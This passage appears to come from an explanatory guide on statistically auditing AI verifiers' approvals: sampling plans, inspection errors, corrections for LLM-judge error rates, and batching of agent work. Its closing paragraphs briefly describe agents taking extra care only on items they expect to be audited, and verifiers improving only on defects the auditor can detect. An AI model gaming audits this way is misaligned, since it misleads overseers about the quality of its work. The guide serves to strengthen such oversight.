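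The formula is an approximation for samples of up to about a tenth of the batch, according to *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025). For a batch of 200, the exact figure is 5.2%.

One way to choose a plan is to fix two points on the curve. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary risks as 5% for rejecting a good batch and 10% for accepting a bad one. If "good" means 1% defective and "bad" means 5%, a sample of 132 that allows up to three defects meets both conditions.

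### When the auditor makes mistakes

These calculations assume that the auditor never makes a mistake. If the auditor misses 40% of defects, a batch with 5% defects looks like one with 3%, and the 50-item plan's chance of accepting it rises from 7.7% to 21.8% (0.97^50). The 132-item plan's chance rises more, from 9.9% to 44%. Increasing the smaller sample from 50 items to 84 would bring its chance of accepting the batch back to 7.7%.

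Statisticians worked out the effects of both kinds of error in the 1970s. *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans* (Khan and Duffuaa, 2002) restates an example that Collins, Case and Bennett published in 1973. Inspectors sample 150 items from a batch of 4,000 and accept the batch if they find five or fewer defects. If the batch fails, they inspect all of it. The table shows this plan's results for a batch with 5% defects, assuming inspectors replace every item they reject with a sound one.

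| Inspectors' errors | Chance of accepting the batch | Average defect rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 1.1% |
| Miss 15% of defects | 38% | 2.3% |
| Reject 1% of sound items | 11% | 0.5% |
| Both | 20% | 1.6% |

When inspectors both miss defects and raise false alarms, more defects remain than with error-free inspection, because the inspectors also miss 15% of defects during the full inspection. The plan still seems to work as intended because the chance of accepting the batch is close to the error-free figure. False alarms reduce the remaining defects only by causing more full inspections, which raises the average number of items inspected from about 3,100 to 3,600.

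False alarms do the most damage when the plan allows no defects. If an auditor wrongly flags 2% of sound items, a flawless batch fails the 50-item plan 64% of the time, so it is worth reproducing or otherwise confirming each flagged defect before rejecting a batch. With several inspectors, Maisano and colleagues found that a majority vote on each item works well even with moderate to high error rates. They also found that requiring every inspector to pass every item makes the plan far too strict unless errors are very rare.

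All these plans treat the inspector's error rates as fixed. *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control* (1978) objected that the rates change with the quality of the incoming work, its complexity and the type of fault. This matters when a person audits approved work, because defects are rare there and people tend to miss rare defects. Mixing rejected work into the auditor's queue makes defects more common and helps hide the verifier's verdict from the auditor.

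### Recovering the true defect rate

An audit can also estimate the defect rate instead of only passing or failing a batch. The calculation is the same one that recovers a defect rate from the share of work a verifier rejects. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call the hit rate TPR (true positive rate) and the false alarm rate FPR (false positive rate). If an auditor flags a share y of the items, the estimated share that is defective, x, is:

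x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. The estimate is uncertain because the auditor saw only a sample, and because the developer measured TPR and FPR on a limited number of items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* combines these sources of uncertainty. With n audited items, and m₁ defective and m₀ sound items used to measure the auditor, the approximate variance is:

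variance of x = [y(1 − y)/n + x² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

The denominator shrinks as TPR approaches FPR, so the uncertainty grows without limit. When they are equal, the auditor flags sound and defective work at the same rate, and its count contains no information about the defect rate. The table shows approximate 95% margins when the true defect rate is 5%, the auditor examines 400 items, and the developer has measured each error rate on 200 items.

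| TPR | FPR | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | ±2 |
| 90% | 1% | ±3 |
| 90% | 10% | ±7 |
| 60% | 10% | ±10 |
| 30% | 10% | ±25 |
| 20% | 10% | ±50 |

Errors in FPR matter most when defects are rare, so the two rates don't need equal numbers of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends measuring both roughly on a small pilot set, then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. For the auditor with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, that means labeling about twelve sound items for every defective one.

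A developer may only need to show that the defect rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, calculate the share of items the auditor would flag if the defect rate were exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. For a limit of 5% and an auditor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, that share is 5.45%. If the auditor examines 1,000 items and the developer measured each rate on 200 items, the auditor must flag fewer than 3.8% for the developer to conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that the work is within the limit. Ignoring the uncertainty in TPR and FPR would give a cut-off of 4.3%, which is too lenient. If the auditor is inaccurate enough, a small sample labelled by people gives a more powerful test on its own than one that uses the auditor.

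### What happened when researchers corrected model judges

The correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended titles were in a given catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, three of the four corrected rates were below zero, because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled items.

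Other corrections use error rates measured on a different kind of material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments were similar. In a labelled set, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The set had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the study had to assume that the same error rates applied to such pairs.

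*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when Fiedler corrected both scores with error rates measured on one model's answers, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% range from 49 to 19 points less. The gap between the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence that Gemma was worse, but the range then ran from 64 points less accurate to 53 points more accurate.

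Prediction-powered inference uses a human-checked sample to correct the model auditor's defect rate directly, without estimating the two error rates. Suppose a model auditor flags 12% of 5,000 approved items. A person then examines a random 300 of the 5,000 and finds that 6% are defective, while the model flagged 13% of the same 300. The model's rate was seven points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all 5,000 is 12% − 7%, or 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method has a smaller variance than the correction formula.

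*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours the formula because it still works when the labelled items have a different mix of good and bad work, provided TPR and FPR stay the same. But a developer auditing a verifier can usually draw the labelled items at random from the approvals, which makes prediction-powered inference the safer choice. In Fiedler's biology test, though, a refined version of the method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points, with a range that excluded the true 4.8.

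### Why approved work needs its own sample

No correction helps if the verifier flags nothing, because with y at zero the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

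The main cause was the software gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It ignored the judge's quality scores. In one set, the gate passed all 220 conversations, although the judge had noted suspected bugs in 125 of them. A team that reviewed only failed conversations would have had nothing to review and might have concluded that the agent worked well.

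The same problem arises, less obviously, when a verifier does reject some work. Suppose it reviews 10,000 changes, 500 of them defective, with the terminal agents' hit rate of 61% and false alarm rate of 10%. It rejects 1,255 changes. A review of these finds that 305 are defective, and would find the same number however many defects the verifier had missed.

The auditor examines 300 of the 8,745 approved changes and finds, say, seven defective. That suggests the verifier missed about 204 defects. Since it caught 305, its miss rate is 204/(204 + 305), or 40%. The 95% range for the defect rate among approvals is 1.1% to 4.7%, so the miss rate could be from about 25% to 58%. A sample of 300 is enough to show that the verifier misses many defects, but not to detect a modest improvement. The auditor also needs to review rejected work to see how much sound work the verifier turns away.

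### Choosing a stronger auditor

Asking the same verifier to check a claim again is a weak audit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge each answer ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model's ten verdicts contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using a different model may help more, but models often make the same mistakes.

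Shared mistakes also make the corrected estimate too low. Suppose the verifier and the auditor both catch every easy defect but miss 60% of the hard half, like the pair of verifiers in the earlier example. The auditor catches 70% of all defects. But the defects left in approved work are all hard, and it catches only 40% of those. If 5% of approvals are defective and the auditor raises no false alarms, it will flag 2%. Dividing that by 0.70 gives an estimate of 2.9%, a little over half the true rate. A developer should therefore measure the auditor's TPR on defects the verifier missed, such as planted faults in work it approved.

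Stronger auditors use evidence that the verifier didn't have:

| Auditor | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running the work on new inputs | Claims that code can settle | Tests only what someone thought to test |
| A person with time to investigate | Judgements and unclear requirements | Costly, and also misses defects |
| Later outcomes, such as crashes or reversed changes | Defects that appear only in use | Slow, and many defects go unreported |

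Human auditors also make mistakes. When two annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged nine. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had missed a real defect. Auditors also should not see the verdict they are auditing. The form that people used to label titles for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper's authors acknowledge that this could have biased the labels towards that verdict.

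For the date-reading program, the auditor could run each sampled fix on thousands of dates and compare the results with those of an established date library. A person could then examine the disagreements and any claims that code can't test. If users later report a bug in a fix that passed the audit, the developer should count it as a miss by both the auditor and the verifier.

### Deming's objection to relying on inspection

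The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers, urged companies to stop depending on inspection for quality and to improve the process instead. Inspection finds a defect only after the company has paid to produce it, and doesn't prevent the next one. If audits keep finding leap-year errors, fixing the producer's instructions is better than adding auditors.

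Another objection to sampling is mathematical. When a process is stable, the number of defects in a sample doesn't predict the number in the rest of the batch. Suppose every item independently has a 2% chance of being defective. If a sample of 50 contains three defects, the expected defect rate in the rest of the batch is still 2%, so the sample is no reason to reject it. Deming's rule for this situation was to inspect either everything or nothing. Inspecting everything is cheaper if the defect rate is higher than the cost of inspecting an item divided by the cost of letting a defect through. If inspecting an item costs $2 and letting a defect through costs $100, the break-even rate is 2%.

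Someone has to know the defect rate of approved work and whether it is stable, and sampling is a way to find out. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, points out that classical sampling plans include restrictions to protect against outliers, such as an occasional very bad batch. An audit also produces the information needed to improve the process.

Deming (1969), in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan*, stresses the distinction between special causes, which are particular events such as a broken tool, and common causes, which are always part of the process. Suppose weekly audits of 200 approvals find four defects on average. If the process has not changed, ten or more will turn up in fewer than 1% of weeks, so a count that high justifies looking for a special cause, such as a model update. A week with six defects is probably ordinary variation,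 and lowering the average requires changing the producer or the verifier rather than investigating that week.

### Whether agents' work forms a batch

Acceptance sampling assumes that the items in a batch are alike. US government sampling rules (*7 CFR Part 43*) define a lot, or batch, as units made "under essentially the same conditions". A week of approvals doesn't meet that definition if the producer's model, the verifier's model or either prompt changed during the week. The developer should start a new batch after each known change. Hosted models can also change without notice, as Opus 4.7 apparently did in the citation tests, so the developer should regularly rerun a fixed set of test items.

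Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics* examines MIL-STD-105D, a US military standard that prescribes lighter inspection after unusually good batches and stricter inspection after bad ones. The same approach could save work when auditing a stable verifier, but the audit should return to its normal level when the model version changes, because the earlier record comes from a different system.

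Agents also produce defects in clusters. An agent that misunderstands a requirement may repeat the mistake in every item of a session. Suppose 1,000 approved changes come from 100 sessions of ten, and every change in five of those sessions is defective. An auditor who examines all the work from five random sessions sees 50 items but has a 77% chance of finding no defects. Drawing the 50 items at random from the whole batch reduces that chance to about 7%. When the auditor does find a defect, others are likely to be in the same session, so it makes sense to check the rest of that session. The auditor should record these additional defects separately, since including them would inflate the estimated defect rate.

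Random selection also makes it harder for agents to adapt to the audit. Some adaptation is welcome. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that suppliers have an incentive to send better batches when poor ones are likely to fail. But an agent that can tell which items the auditor will examine may take more care only with those. Choosing the sample after the verifier has given its verdict, and hiding the choice from the agents, prevents this.

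Random selection can't stop agents from adapting to what the auditor checks. If a developer uses audit results to train a verifier or revise its prompt, the verifier may improve only on the defects that the auditor can find. The measured defect rate would then fall while other defects still got through. The developer can guard against this by occasionally using a different kind of auditor, such as a person if the usual auditor is a program, and never using those results for training or prompt changes.
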